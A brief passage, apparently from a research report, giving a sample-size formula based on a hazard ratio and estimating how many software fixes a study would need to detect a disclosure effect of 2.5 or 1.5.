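$$\frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln \text{HR})^2}.$$

A study would need about 37 fixes to detect an effect as large as the factor of 2.5 that Arora and colleagues estimated for disclosure. It would need about 190 to detect a factor of 1.5. One developer may not be able to supply that many in a year, but several together easily could.
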